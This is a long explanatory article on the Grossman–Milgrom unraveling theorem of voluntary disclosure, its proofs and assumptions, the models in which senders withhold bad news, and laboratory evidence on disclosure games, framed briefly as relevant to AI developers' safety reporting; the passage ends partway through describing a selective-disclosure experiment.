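# The unraveling result: when sellers disclose what they know, and what this implies for AI safety reporting

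## The 1981 result and its proof

The unraveling result is a theorem in information economics, which studies dealings in which one side knows more than the other. It applies to a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove claims about it to buyers who cannot judge it for themselves. In 1981 Sanford Grossman of the University of Chicago and Paul Milgrom of Northwestern University published proofs that such a seller will reveal the quality even when it is poor, because buyers assume the worst about whatever the seller withholds. Where the theorem holds, buyers do not need a law to force disclosure. AI developers also know things about their products that outsiders do not, including their models' safety test results, so the theorem bears on whether governments can leave safety reporting to developers or have to require it.

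### The problem of hidden quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to explain the problem. An owner learns over time whether a car is good or a "lemon", but a buyer cannot tell, so both kinds sell at one price. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the average quality on offer falls. In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then at most p/2, which buyers value at no more than three quarters of p, so no cars are sold at any price.

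Akerlof's owners cannot prove what they know. *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification* (Viscusi, 1978) considers sellers who can. Above-average sellers can get their quality certified instead of leaving the market, and the process "unravels from the top down". *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) traces the theorem's name to that note. *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) is another forerunner, and Grossman generalized its result the following year.

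### The game

The theorem concerns a game between a sender, such as a seller, and a receiver, such as a buyer. The sender knows a quality that the receiver does not, called the sender's type. The receiver sees what the sender discloses and acts on it.

The sender knows the type and moves first, deciding what to disclose. The receiver knows only which types are possible and how likely each one is. After seeing the disclosure, or the silence, the receiver estimates the type and acts on that estimate by paying a price or choosing how much to buy. The sender always prefers a higher estimate, whatever the true type.

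The proof depends mostly on a rule about what the seller may say. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, treats a disclosure as a set of possible qualities that must include the true one. The seller of a one-ounce diamond may say that it weighs one ounce or that it weighs at least half an ounce, but not that it weighs two ounces. The seller may also say nothing, which is equivalent to naming every possible weight. Economists call this verifiable disclosure, meaning that a statement can be vague or incomplete but not false.

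Grossman gives two reasons for leaving lies out of his model. First, he wanted to know what a law that compels disclosure would add to a law that already forbids fraud. Second, where anyone can check a claim for free after the sale, an honest seller will guarantee it, so buyers can treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. For example, a seller can let the buyer return a diamond if an objective party finds that it weighs less than claimed. Leaving lies out limits the theorem to things that a third party can check. A doctor can prove which medical school he attended, but "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to verify.

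Two other kinds of communication are easy to confuse with this one. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines cheap talk as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Wolitzky (2024) notes in *Lecture 4* that cheap talk conveys nothing when the sender always wants the same response from the receiver. Costly signaling conveys information through expense. In Michael Spence's model of education, talented workers buy more schooling than less talented ones, and employers infer ability from the schooling.

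### A worked example

Suppose quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. A seller who discloses a quality of 4 gets 4. The price a silent seller gets depends on which other sellers are silent.

If every seller stays silent, buyers expect the average of the five types, which is 3, so sellers of quality 4 and 5 do better by disclosing. Once they disclose, only sellers of quality 1, 2 and 3 remain silent, and each earns 2. The seller of quality 3 then does better by disclosing, which lowers what silent sellers earn to 1.5. The seller of quality 2 then discloses too, so the only seller still silent earns 1.

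| Types still silent | What silence earns | Who gains by disclosing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | nobody |

This chain is the unraveling. Its rounds are steps in an argument and need not take time, so a buyer who can follow the reasoning goes straight to the last row and pays a silent seller 1. The seller of quality 1 gets the same price whether it discloses or stays silent, and buyers learn its quality either way. The chain cannot stop earlier, because in any silent group with two or more types, the best seller is better than the group's average and gains by disclosing.

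The starting odds don't change where the unraveling ends, but they do change how strong the incentive to disclose is. If 99 sellers in 100 had quality 5 and the other had quality 1, silence would at first earn 4.96. The good sellers would still disclose, but they would gain only 0.04, so even a very small disclosure cost could cancel the gain.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, used the same five numbers in a laboratory game. A sender learns one of the numbers and either reveals it or stays silent, and a receiver guesses it. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when it is more accurate. The game has a single solution of the kind the theorem describes, in which every sender with a number above 1 reveals it and receivers guess 1 when the sender is silent.

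Sellers in these examples either name the exact quality or say nothing, but Grossman's own example also allows statements in between. A seller offers a box of apples. Buyers can tell from its size that it holds between zero and 100, and they know that the seller has counted. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said, "There are at least three apples in the box." By the same reasoning, "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by saying "at least seven". Buyers who make this kind of skeptical inference assume the worst case consistent with the disclosure, so the seller gains nothing by being vague.

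### Grossman's proof

The general proof works by contradiction. Grossman ranks the possible qualities by what buyers would pay for each if they knew the quality. A seller can always disclose the exact quality and collect that price. In equilibrium, nobody can gain by acting differently given what the others do, so no seller gets less than that price.

Now suppose that the seller would make the same disclosure at two different qualities. The buyer cannot tell them apart and pays a price that makes the purchase just worthwhile on average. That price is a bargain if the quality is high, so the high-quality seller gets less than the product's full price, which we have just seen cannot happen. The seller must therefore make a different disclosure at each quality, and the buyer can work out the quality from whatever the seller says.

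Grossman proved this for a monopolist, which is the harder case. He thought it "reasonably obvious" that good sellers would set themselves apart from bad ones if they were free to enter the market, but a monopolist has no rivals to stand out from. The monopoly case also matters because buyers tend to know least about new products, which often come from a single firm. He also assumed that buyer and seller had never dealt before and never would again, to give the seller the most reason to stay silent. Buyers in his model have no experience of which sellers tend to disclose, so they infer quality by asking which sellers could profit from saying so little.

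### Milgrom's proof

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion with a shorter proof and credited Grossman with essentially the same argument. He called his model a persuasion game and meant it to cover regulatory decisions and courtroom battles as well as sales. In the model, a salesman has a fixed number of pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer buys more when the estimated quality is higher, and the salesman's commission rises with the quantity bought.

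Proposition 6 of the paper is that the salesman always uses "a strategy of full disclosure". Milgrom means that the report hides nothing that would change the buyer's decision, so "at least six apples" counts as full disclosure if the buyer correctly takes it to mean six. The proof has four steps and uses x for the data the salesman holds and r(x) for the report he chooses.

1. The salesman could always report x exactly, and the buyer would then base the purchase on x. Since he chose r(x), that report must lead the buyer to take at least as much.
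2. The buyer's purchases rise with the estimate of quality. So the estimate after r(x) is at least as high as the estimate that x itself would support, and this is true for every possible x.
3. Now average over all the data that the salesman might have held. Both kinds of estimate average out to the same number, the quality that the buyer expected before hearing anything. This is a standard identity in probability, and it means that a rational buyer's estimates cannot be too high on average.
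4. If one quantity is never below another and the two have the same average, they must be equal throughout. So the buyer's estimate after the report always matches the estimate that the full data would support.

The five-type example shows why this works. If types 1 and 2 both stayed silent, buyers would estimate 1.5, which is half a point too high for type 1 only because it is half a point too low for type 2. Type 2 can correct the estimate by disclosing. In general, no seller can keep an estimate that is too high, because the sellers it underrates can disclose.

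Milgrom had to choose the equilibrium concept carefully. The usual one, Nash equilibrium, requires only that each player's strategy be a best reply to the other's. That allows an outcome in which the buyer ignores all reports and buys as if the product were of average quality, while the salesman reports nothing useful. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, because the buyer would ignore a better report and the salesman's actual reports contain nothing worth acting on. Milgrom found this outcome unnatural because a buyer who did receive precise evidence of high quality would want to act on it.

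He therefore used a stricter concept, the sequential equilibrium of David Kreps and Robert Wilson. It requires the buyer to draw a conclusion consistent with any report the salesman could make, including reports he never makes in equilibrium, and to purchase accordingly. The first step of the proof relies on this requirement, because the buyer has to take an exact report into account. Grossman dealt with the same difficulty by specifying what buyers would infer from every possible disclosure. In both versions, the result depends on how buyers would react to disclosures that the seller does not make in equilibrium.

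### What the proofs assume

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result and call them "often strong". Each of them can fail. Put in terms of senders and receivers, and together with the ban on lying, they come to this:

- The sender knows the type, and receivers know that the sender knows it. Otherwise silence could be a sign of ignorance.
- Disclosure costs nothing, and neither does checking it.
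- The sender cannot make a false statement.
- All receivers rank the types in the same order and will pay something for any improvement. Dranove and Jin put this as a single dimension of quality and buyers who are all alike. Grossman allows a product to have many characteristics, but his buyers are identical, so they agree on the ranking.
- Receivers know which types exist and how common each one is.
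- The sender is a monopolist, or sells in a competitive market where no firm has to worry about how its rivals will react.
- Receivers draw the right conclusion from silence, which people often fail to do.

Milgrom pointed out a further assumption. In his model, the buyer can check both the product data and the statement "I have reported everything I know." The buyer knows how many pieces of data exist and can therefore tell when one is missing. Suppose that a salesman has ten test results and shows seven. A buyer who knows about all ten will assume that the other three are bad, but a buyer who does not know how many tests were run cannot tell that any are missing. Milgrom suggested modeling this second case by assuming that the buyer cannot verify how much data exists, but he did not pursue the idea.

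Grossman offered a partial way around the assumption that buyers can check quality. A buyer may be unable to verify how well a manufacturer built a car but can easily see whether it breaks down, so the seller can guarantee against breakdown instead. With a complete warranty, the buyer no longer needs to know the quality. If a seller offers less than a complete warranty, a risk-averse buyer can infer that the terms favor the seller at the buyer's expense, and refuse. This argument requires that buyers cannot affect the chance of a breakdown. Grossman said he was somewhat surprised that warranties were not more common. For example, he could buy insurance against theft, but not from the firm that sold burglar alarms.

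### Grossman on disclosure laws

Grossman concluded from the theorem that if disclosure is costless, government has no role in encouraging it, because sellers will disclose anyway. He was answering an argument sometimes made for compulsory disclosure, that it would cost sellers almost nothing and that sellers keep quiet in order to mislead. His conclusion does not apply to laws against lying, because the theorem assumes that sellers are honest.

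He also thought a mandate could do harm. American securities law requires the issuer of a new stock to disclose every fact that is material to a purchaser. Some investments go badly for reasons that nobody could fully predict, and buyers can then sue, claim that the issuer left something out, and search its records for evidence. An issuer who expects this will disclose an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant. Buyers have to interpret it all, and the disclosures may become so noisy that they no longer reveal the seller's quality, in which case buyers could learn less than they would have inferred from a seller's silence without the law.

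Grossman conceded part of the case for such laws in a footnote. He thought they were broad for a reason. If buyers cared about a few specific facts, they could ask for them, and the theorem would apply. A mandate appears to help where a buyer "literally has no idea of what to ask". A house can have so many possible defects that certifying the soundness of every part would cost far more than having the seller report the defects he knows about. A duty to disclose anything material is meant to produce that shorter list, although Grossman believed the threat of lawsuits could raise costs again.

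His case against mandates covers only costless disclosure, because the theorem fails once disclosure has a cost. He added that costly search and disclosure have important effects on third parties, which he had not analyzed. He asked readers to treat the policy conclusion with "extreme caution".

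## When theory predicts that senders stay silent

Unraveling continues only as long as someone in the silent group gains by disclosing. Since 1981 economists have found many conditions under which nobody in that group gains. Several of these conditions lead to a disclosure threshold, a quality level above which sellers disclose their quality and below which they stay silent.

An example shows how the threshold depends on conditions. Suppose that quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and that buyers pay whatever quality they expect. If the threshold is t, the average quality of sellers below it is t/2, and the average of all sellers is 1/2. A seller at the threshold must earn the same by disclosing as by staying silent, because otherwise sellers just above or just below it would switch. Under the 1981 assumptions, this condition is t = t/2, so the threshold is zero.

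### Costly disclosure

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Robert Verrecchia (1983) modeled disclosure as costly. If disclosure costs c, a seller at the threshold quality t keeps t − c by disclosing and gets t/2, the average quality of silent sellers, by staying silent. These are equal when t = 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps the bottom fifth of sellers silent, and buyers pay them their true average of 0.1. A seller of quality 0.15 accepts that price because disclosing would leave only 0.05. At a cost of 1/2 or more, nobody discloses, since even a seller with a perfect product would keep no more than the overall average after paying the cost. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, shows that, in general, the threshold minus the cost equals the average quality of everyone below the threshold.

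Sellers as a group gain nothing from spending on disclosure. Buyers pay 1/2 on average regardless of who discloses, so when four in five sellers spend 0.1 each, the average seller ends up with 0.42. Sellers would do better on average if they could all commit to silence. A mandate would make the bottom fifth pay as well, reducing the average to 0.40. In this example, every product sells regardless of what buyers learn, so information only changes who gets how much. But Jovanovic found too much disclosure even where information has wider value. He concluded that the government should subsidize sales without disclosure and found no support for a mandate. He also warned that the results seem to depend on special features of his model, in particular the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent quality.

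Disclosure can also be costly because rivals learn from it. Smith mainly asks whether good news for the firm is also good news for its competitors. A firm that has cut its production costs can please investors and discourage rivals by announcing it, so unraveling still works. A firm that has found strong demand for a product that others could make will attract competitors by saying so. In a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, an established firm faces one possible entrant. If entry is cheap or the market already looks promising, the entrant will probably come anyway, so the firm may as well disclose. If entry is expensive or the market looks poor, the entrant's decision depends on what the firm discloses, so the firm may stay silent.

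The best news can then stay hidden along with the worst. Alfred Wagenhofer, also in 1990, found equilibria in which firms disclose only middling values. Investors who assumed that every silent firm had bad news would be wrong about some of them. The cost of disclosure may also fall with time. Zhu notes in the slides *Verrecchia (1983)* that the disclosure threshold falls as information becomes less useful to rivals, which could explain why some firms report late.

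Competition can stop unraveling even when disclosure costs nothing. Hotz and Xiao studied firms whose products differ in several attributes and whose customers want different things. Better-informed customers may respond more strongly to price, which forces firms to compete harder and lowers their profits, so even firms with good products may stay silent.

### Uncertain evidence

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers can hide bad news even when disclosure is free and rivals don't matter, as long as the buyer is unsure whether the seller has any evidence. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the model further in 1988.

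Suppose that a seller has evidence with probability p and cannot prove having none. Two groups are now silent. Sellers without evidence make up a share 1 − p of all sellers, and their average quality is 1/2. Sellers who have evidence of a quality below t make up a share pt, and their average is t/2. Buyers cannot tell the groups apart, so they pay every silent seller the average of both. At the threshold, that price equals t:

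t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0. The solution is t = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p.

If p is 0.75, then s is 1/2 and t is 1/3. Out of 100 sellers, 25 have no evidence, and their products are worth 1/2 on average. Another 25 have evidence that their products are worth less than 1/3, and these are worth 1/6 on average. Buyers pay each of these 50 sellers 1/3. A seller with evidence of a value of 0.3 would get less by disclosing it, although its product is better than most of the others whose sellers are hiding evidence. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe such firms as riding on the coattails of firms that know nothing. The sellers with no evidence lose as a result, since they get 1/3 for products worth 1/2 on average.

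Even a small doubt about whether a seller has evidence lets a sizable share of those who have it stay silent. If only one seller in 100 lacks evidence, t is 1/11, so about 9% of the sellers who have evidence still withhold it. Raising the stakes reduces the silence caused by disclosure costs, but not the silence caused by this doubt. If quality ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a disclosure cost of 0.1 would silence only 2% of sellers, but with p at 0.75, a third of the sellers with evidence would still withhold it. Smith proves a similar result for normally distributed values, where neither the average nor the spread affects how often firms disclose.

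Smith thinks this model suits drug trials, which produce verifiable results at times that outsiders cannot predict. It suits company earnings less well, because a firm nearly always knows something about its own earnings.

Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, show that doubt about whether the sender knows anything rules out full disclosure under a wide range of preferences. Which news stays hidden depends on what the sender wants. A manager who wants the highest possible share price hides the worst news. A manager who wants a price close to the firm's true value, as Warren Buffett said he did in 1988, may hide moderately bad news, because silence then leaves the price only slightly too high. But this manager discloses terrible news, because silence would leave the price much higher than even the manager wants.

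The buyer may instead know that the seller has evidence but not how much, the case Milgrom left for later work. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, uses the example of a new hedge fund that trades with internal money before it opens to outside investors. Investors do not know when trading began, so the manager can drop the early weeks from the record. However long the record is, investors always have some suspicion that the manager left out earlier weeks. Managers in Jiang's model sometimes include poor early returns, because a fund with a short history cannot imitate a long record.

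Sellers without evidence would like to prove that they have none. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor could not certify this but that a government might find out, since it can issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. However, *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) finds that when firms risk being sued for hiding bad news, they disclose less good news. If firms with bad news have to speak up, silence looks less suspicious, so firms with good news have less reason to pay for disclosure. The paper still concludes that stricter liability may be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when disclosure would help rivals.

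### Naive receivers

Buyers in these models always draw the right conclusion from silence. Suppose instead that they give weight x to the naive belief that a silent seller is average, and weight 1 − x to the correct estimate, t/2, where t is the quality below which sellers stay silent. They then pay a silent seller x/2 + (1 − x)t/2. Setting this price equal to t gives t = x/(1 + x). With x at 0.25, the threshold t is 0.2. If buyers are completely naive, it is 1/2, so sellers of above-average quality still disclose.

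A naive weight of 0.25 keeps the same bottom fifth of sellers silent as a disclosure cost of 0.1, but only naivety makes buyers overpay. The silent sellers' products are worth 0.1 on average, and buyers pay 0.1 for them with the disclosure cost but 0.2 with naivety.

Naivety can also produce the same threshold as uncertain evidence. A naive weight of 1/2 gives a threshold of 1/3, the same as when three sellers in four have evidence. In the uncertain-evidence case, half of the silent sellers have no evidence and are average as a group, so buyers are right to give that possibility a weight of 1/2. An observer who knows only that sellers below 1/3 stay silent cannot tell whether buyers are making a mistake. Laboratory experiments can distinguish the two cases because the researcher knows what each sender saw.

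Some buyers may not know there is anything to ask about. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, model a monopolist that sells to some consumers who know that a product might have a harmful effect and to others who have never considered it. The more unaware consumers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose, because disclosure would alert them. If the firm can target its message at aware consumers, it discloses more, but the others remain unaware. Li, Peitz and Zhao suggest that a regulator may want to require disclosure in such a market.

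### The choice whether to test

So far, whether a seller has evidence has been a matter of chance, but firms often choose whether to test their products. A duty to disclose the results can then backfire. Suppose a test costs 0.1 and reveals the seller's quality, and that buyers cannot see whether the seller has run one.

If disclosure is voluntary and nobody tests, a silent seller gets a price of 1/2. A seller who tests can disclose a result above 1/2 and hide anything lower, which raises the expected price by 1/8. That is more than the test costs, so sellers start to test. As more of them test, buyers become more suspicious of silence, and the gain from testing grows, until every seller tests and discloses the result.

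With a duty to disclose, a seller who tests has to accept a price equal to the result, which is 1/2 on average. A seller who does not test also gets 1/2, because buyers know that it would have had to disclose any result. The test does not raise the expected price, so no seller pays for one, and buyers never get the information that the duty was meant to give them. *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) examines the same choice when testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers have little reason to believe a seller who claims not to have tested, since it could have taken the free test and hidden the result. A duty to disclose makes that claim believable.

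In this example the lost tests do no harm, because the results would only have moved money between buyers and sellers. Polinsky and Shavell study products that can injure people, where some consumers should stop buying if the risk is high. They also let testing costs differ among firms. Some firms test under either rule, but more do so when disclosure is voluntary, because they can hide a bad result and they suffer more from having no result to show. Under a mandate, however, bad results reach consumers, and consumers do not mistake an ignorant firm for one with something to hide. Either rule can be better overall, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which.

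*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell 1994) had been more favorable to mandates. In its model, voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to investigate, and mandatory disclosure is desirable for sellers. The two papers can be reconciled by asking how much of a test's value the seller receives. If the price rises by the full value of the information, the seller needs no further reward for testing. But in Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm under a mandate receives only half of the social value of a test when demand is linear, so the freedom to hide bad results makes up for some of the shortfall. Shavell reaches a different conclusion for buyers, who may need the freedom to stay silent. For example, an oil company would have little reason to survey land if it had to tell the owner what it found before making an offer.

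Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, point out that Shavell's result also assumes that buyer and seller are equally informed before anyone investigates. When owners know more from the start, as they often do, a mandate no longer produces the ideal outcome.

A duty to disclose does not reduce testing in several other situations:

- The sender learns the information without trying. A homeowner finds termites by living in the house. Pavan and Tirole (2023), in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, find that a mandate is always optimal for such information but needs strong conditions when someone has to go looking for it.
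- Receivers can see which tests the sender ran, though not the results. Pavan and Tirole cite a proof by Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica that disclosure rules then make no difference in equilibria where nobody randomizes.
- The firm must compensate customers for any harm, whether or not it was careful. Polinsky and Shavell show that the two disclosure rules are then equivalent, because fully insured customers do not care about the risk. The firm still has a reason to test, since the result tells it what price will cover its liability. Liability for negligence alone does not have this effect, because careful firms escape it.
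- The law requires the test as well as the result. This works only as far as regulators know what to ask for. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one.

A sender who reveals everything they find may still have chosen a test that provides little information. Escudé (2026), in *Covert learning and disclosure*, gives the example of a sender who wants a receiver to believe a claim that has a 25% chance of being true. The sender earns 3 if the receiver comes to think the claim is at least 80% likely, 1 if the receiver thinks it is at least 40% but less than 80% likely, and nothing otherwise. If the receiver could watch the testing, the sender would choose a test whose good result raised the probability to 80%, and would earn about 0.94 on average.

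Now suppose that the sender tests in secret and can prove only that a result put the chance at 50% or more. The sender could switch to an easier test that produces good results more often. The receiver expects this and takes any good result to mean a chance of exactly 50%. The sender therefore runs the 50% test and earns 0.5 on average. The receiver learns everything the sender discovered, but the sender discovered less than a stricter test would have shown. If the sender could also prove a chance of 90% or more, it would run a test that strict and earn about 0.83. A sender that can prove more may therefore run a more informative test. *Test Design* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that sellers who choose their own tests tend to choose simple pass/fail ones, and that raising the pass mark could give buyers more information.

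### Few choices and limited attention

The proofs also assume that receivers respond to every small improvement, but many decisions offer only a few options. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) describes a buyer who will buy a product if its expected quality is at least 1/2, and a bundle with an add-on if it is at least 3/4. Quality is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose first that the seller profits only from the bundle. If the buyer knew the exact quality, only sellers in the top quarter could sell the bundle. But if every seller in the top half says only "at least 1/2", the buyer expects 3/4 and takes the bundle. The best sellers have no reason to say more because they are already selling the bundle.

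Some sellers can even do better than others with higher quality. Suppose the product alone earns half as much as the bundle. In the seller's best equilibrium, sellers with qualities above 11/16 make the same vague statement as those between 1/4 and 5/16. The average quality of this combined group is exactly 3/4, so they all sell the bundle. A seller of quality 0.6 sells only the product, because it cannot truthfully make the same statement and gains nothing by revealing 0.6. Full disclosure is still an equilibrium, and the best one for buyers, but we cannot tell from theory alone which equilibrium people will reach.

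Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, study a receiver whose many choices let them take the whole gain from disclosure. For example, the sender may be a customer who can prove how much a product is worth to them, and the receiver a monopolist who sets the price. A customer who proves a value of 0.8 will face a price of 0.8 and gain nothing, so customers may stay silent or disclose only part of what they know. If values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the monopolist charges a silent customer 1/2. If customers with values below 1/2 all prove that and nothing more, the monopolist will charge them 1/4, and those with values above 1/4 will buy the product.

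Ali and colleagues prove that voluntary disclosure can produce almost any division of gains that could result from releasing information in some way. They apply this to health insurance, where disclosing genetic information could leave customers better or worse off depending on the equilibrium. A 2008 law bars health insurers in the United States from basing contracts on genetic test results.

Receivers may also be unable to absorb everything a sender could show them. Milgrom's Proposition 7 covers a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N pieces of data. In one equilibrium, the seller always reports the k most favorable pieces, and the buyer assumes that each unreported piece is no better than the worst one reported. For example, suppose a product has ten independent test scores, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and the seller reports a 9, an 8 and a 7. The buyer should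 expect the other seven scores to average 3.5, which makes the expected average of all ten 4.85, compared with 8 for the three reported.

As in Milgrom's main model, the buyer has to know N, the number of tests. The third best of ten such scores averages about 7.3, and the third best of 100 averages about 9.7. A seller who can secretly run more tests can therefore make a mediocre product look excellent to a buyer who assumes there were ten.

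The remedies differ because the reasons for silence do:

| What stops unraveling | Who stays silent | Remedy it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure costs c | Qualities below 2c | Cheaper verification; a mandate only if the information is worth its cost |
| Rivals learn from disclosure | Often senders with good news that would attract rivals | Confidential or delayed reporting |
| The sender may have no evidence | Senders without evidence, and those with evidence below s/(1 + s) | Investigators who can establish what the sender knows |
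| Receivers give weight x to a naive belief | Qualities below x/(1 + x) | Warnings about silence, or a mandate |
| The sender chooses whether to test | Under a duty to disclose, senders who avoid testing | Required or observable tests; liability for all harm |
| Receivers have few options | Senders who gain from a vague claim | Exact results in place of broad categories |
| The receiver takes the whole gain | Possibly any sender | Limits on how receivers may use the information |
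| Receivers absorb only k of N facts | Senders, about all but their k best facts | A fixed list of facts to report, and a count of all tests |

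## What experiments and markets show

Laboratory experiments can test the theorem more cleanly than market data can, because a researcher can make disclosure free, give every sender evidence and tell the receivers so. If senders still hide bad news, disclosure costs and missing evidence cannot be the reason.

### The five-number game

In a study published in its final version in 2021, Jin and colleagues ran their guessing game with 324 subjects at Harvard Business School. A computer paired the subjects at random in each of 45 rounds, for a total of 7,290 pairings. The sender in each pair could "report" the secret number or "skip". Receivers knew that a blank space meant the sender had skipped.

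According to the 2018 version of the paper, senders reported more than 90% of the 4s and 5s and more than 80% of the 3s, but only 44.5% of the 2s and 11.0% of the 1s. In theory they should report every 2, so unraveling was substantial but incomplete.

Subjects who got no feedback after each round guessed an average of 2.24 after silence if they kept one role throughout, and 2.28 if their roles changed at random. Subjects who saw the secret number after every round guessed an average of 1.90 after silence. A sender who reports a 2 should get a guess of 2, so by these averages, hiding a 2 benefited senders only when receivers had no feedback.

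The gain from silence was small, however. In the no-feedback sessions with changing roles, receivers guessed 2.28 on average when the sender was silent and 2.24 when the sender reported a 2. Some receivers guessed above 2 even when shown a 2, which Jin and colleagues attribute to confusion and to generosity toward the sender. When they repeated those sessions with 212 subjects at New York University, a reported 2 did slightly better than silence, at 2.10 against 2.08. Senders with a 2 had little at stake, which may be why they varied so much in whether they reported it.

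Receivers made a larger mistake. In the Harvard sessions with changing roles, the hidden numbers averaged 1.80, so the average guess of 2.28 was about half a point too high. A receiver who inferred nothing from silence would guess 3. The average guess lay 40% of the way from 1.80 to 3, which corresponds to a naive weight of 0.4 in the model of naive receivers.

After the last round, the researchers asked subjects to estimate what the other side had done. Senders' estimates were close. Without feedback, they put the average guess after silence at 2.27 when roles were fixed and 2.14 when roles changed. Receivers thought senders had reported far fewer 2s and 3s than they had, which made silence seem to imply a higher number than it did. When roles changed, the same people who judged silence well as senders made this mistake as receivers. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver's task is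 harder because receivers must think hypothetically about what a sender would have done with a number they cannot see.

Receivers lost about the same share of what they could have earned when the payoffs were ten times larger for one extra decision. They also still guessed too high after silence when there were ten possible numbers instead of five. Their guesses averaged 3.42, while the hidden numbers averaged 2.62.

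Senders are probably partly responsible for incomplete unraveling. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, cite an experiment by Volker Benndorf, Dorothea Kübler and Hans-Theo Normann in which a computer played the receiver. Unraveling was still incomplete, even though the computer could not be naive.

### Feedback and auctions

Feedback worked by correcting people who had just guessed too high. They guessed lower the next time a sender stayed silent, and in the last 15 rounds they hardly overestimated hidden numbers. Senders responded by moving toward disclosing every number except 1.

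In most markets, buyers cannot all be told the truth after every purchase. A diner does not learn a restaurant's inspection score from the meal, and most people buy a house too rarely to learn much from the last purchase. In an article for VoxEU, the researchers favored an easier substitute, telling receivers how often senders had reported each number. This improved guesses and raised disclosure, though not to 100%. In the 2018 version of their paper, they were more cautious, because behavior moved toward the theory much more slowly with these totals than with feedback after each round.

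An older experiment came much closer to full unraveling. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), in *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, let sellers either reveal an item's quality or make buyers bid blind. Buyers did not assume the worst immediately, but over time the quality of blind-bid items and their prices fell, and "assume the worst" came to describe buyers' behavior well.

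Competition among buyers seems unlikely to explain their skepticism, although it distinguishes them from Jin and colleagues' receivers, who each guessed alone. The highest bidder wins an auction, so the most optimistic buyer tends to set the price, which should reward sellers for staying silent. Learning is a better explanation, and Farina and Leccese compare the auctions to the guessing game's feedback sessions. Jin and colleagues caution that auctions have their own biases, so bids measure what buyers infer from silence less directly than guesses do.

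Some evidence of the same learning comes from outside the laboratory. In a study cited by Farina and Leccese, Thomas Bourveau, Matthias Breuer and Robert Stoumbos found that learning increased disclosure by streetcar companies in the 1890s.

### More than one fact to disclose

Most products have more than one attribute, so a seller can disclose the good ones and leave out the rest. Farina and Leccese tested whether people are more suspicious when a sender discloses one fact and omits another than when the sender discloses nothing. They recruited 120 students at the University of Maryland and gave them no feedback. Half played the guessing game with one number and half with two. In the two-number game, the sender could report both numbers, either one, or neither.

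The table compares their results with the no-feedback sessions at Harvard and New York University in which roles changed at random.

| | Harvard | New York University | Maryland, one number | Maryland, two numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of 1s reported | 11% | 6% | 6% | 16% |
| Share of 2s reported | 43% | 40% | 29% | 51% |
| Share of 3s reported | 78% | 86% | 73% | 77% |
| Share of 4s reported | 93% | 98% | 92% | 91% |
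| Share of 5s reported | 93% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Average hidden number | 1.80 | 1.63 | 1.79 | 1.87 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.28 | 2.08 | 2.25 | 2.58 |

When senders had two numbers to report instead of one, they reported more of the bad ones. They expected receivers to guess 1.75 for a blank next to a reported number and 1.97 if both were blank. Receivers guessed higher than that, and their guesses about hidden numbers were also higher, and further above the truth, than in the one-number game. Senders had disclosed more because they expected receivers to be more suspicious of blanks than they were. It is unclear how long the extra disclosure would last if senders could see the guesses.

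Senders also disclosed selectively. In 37% of rounds they reported only one of their two numbers, and in most of those rounds they withheld the lower one.

The best recent experiment on this kind of selection is *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026). It tested Milgrom's case of a sender who has N pieces of evidence and can show only K of them, using 414 students at Columbia and New York University. The sender knows whether an urn is red or yellow and sees N balls from it, each with a letter from A to D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls are As and 10% are Ds. In the yellow urn, 10% are As and 45% are Ds. The sender shows the receiver up to K balls, and the receiver states the chance that the urn is red. The higher the stated chance, the more the sender earns. Both players know N and K, and both see everything after each of the 30 rounds.

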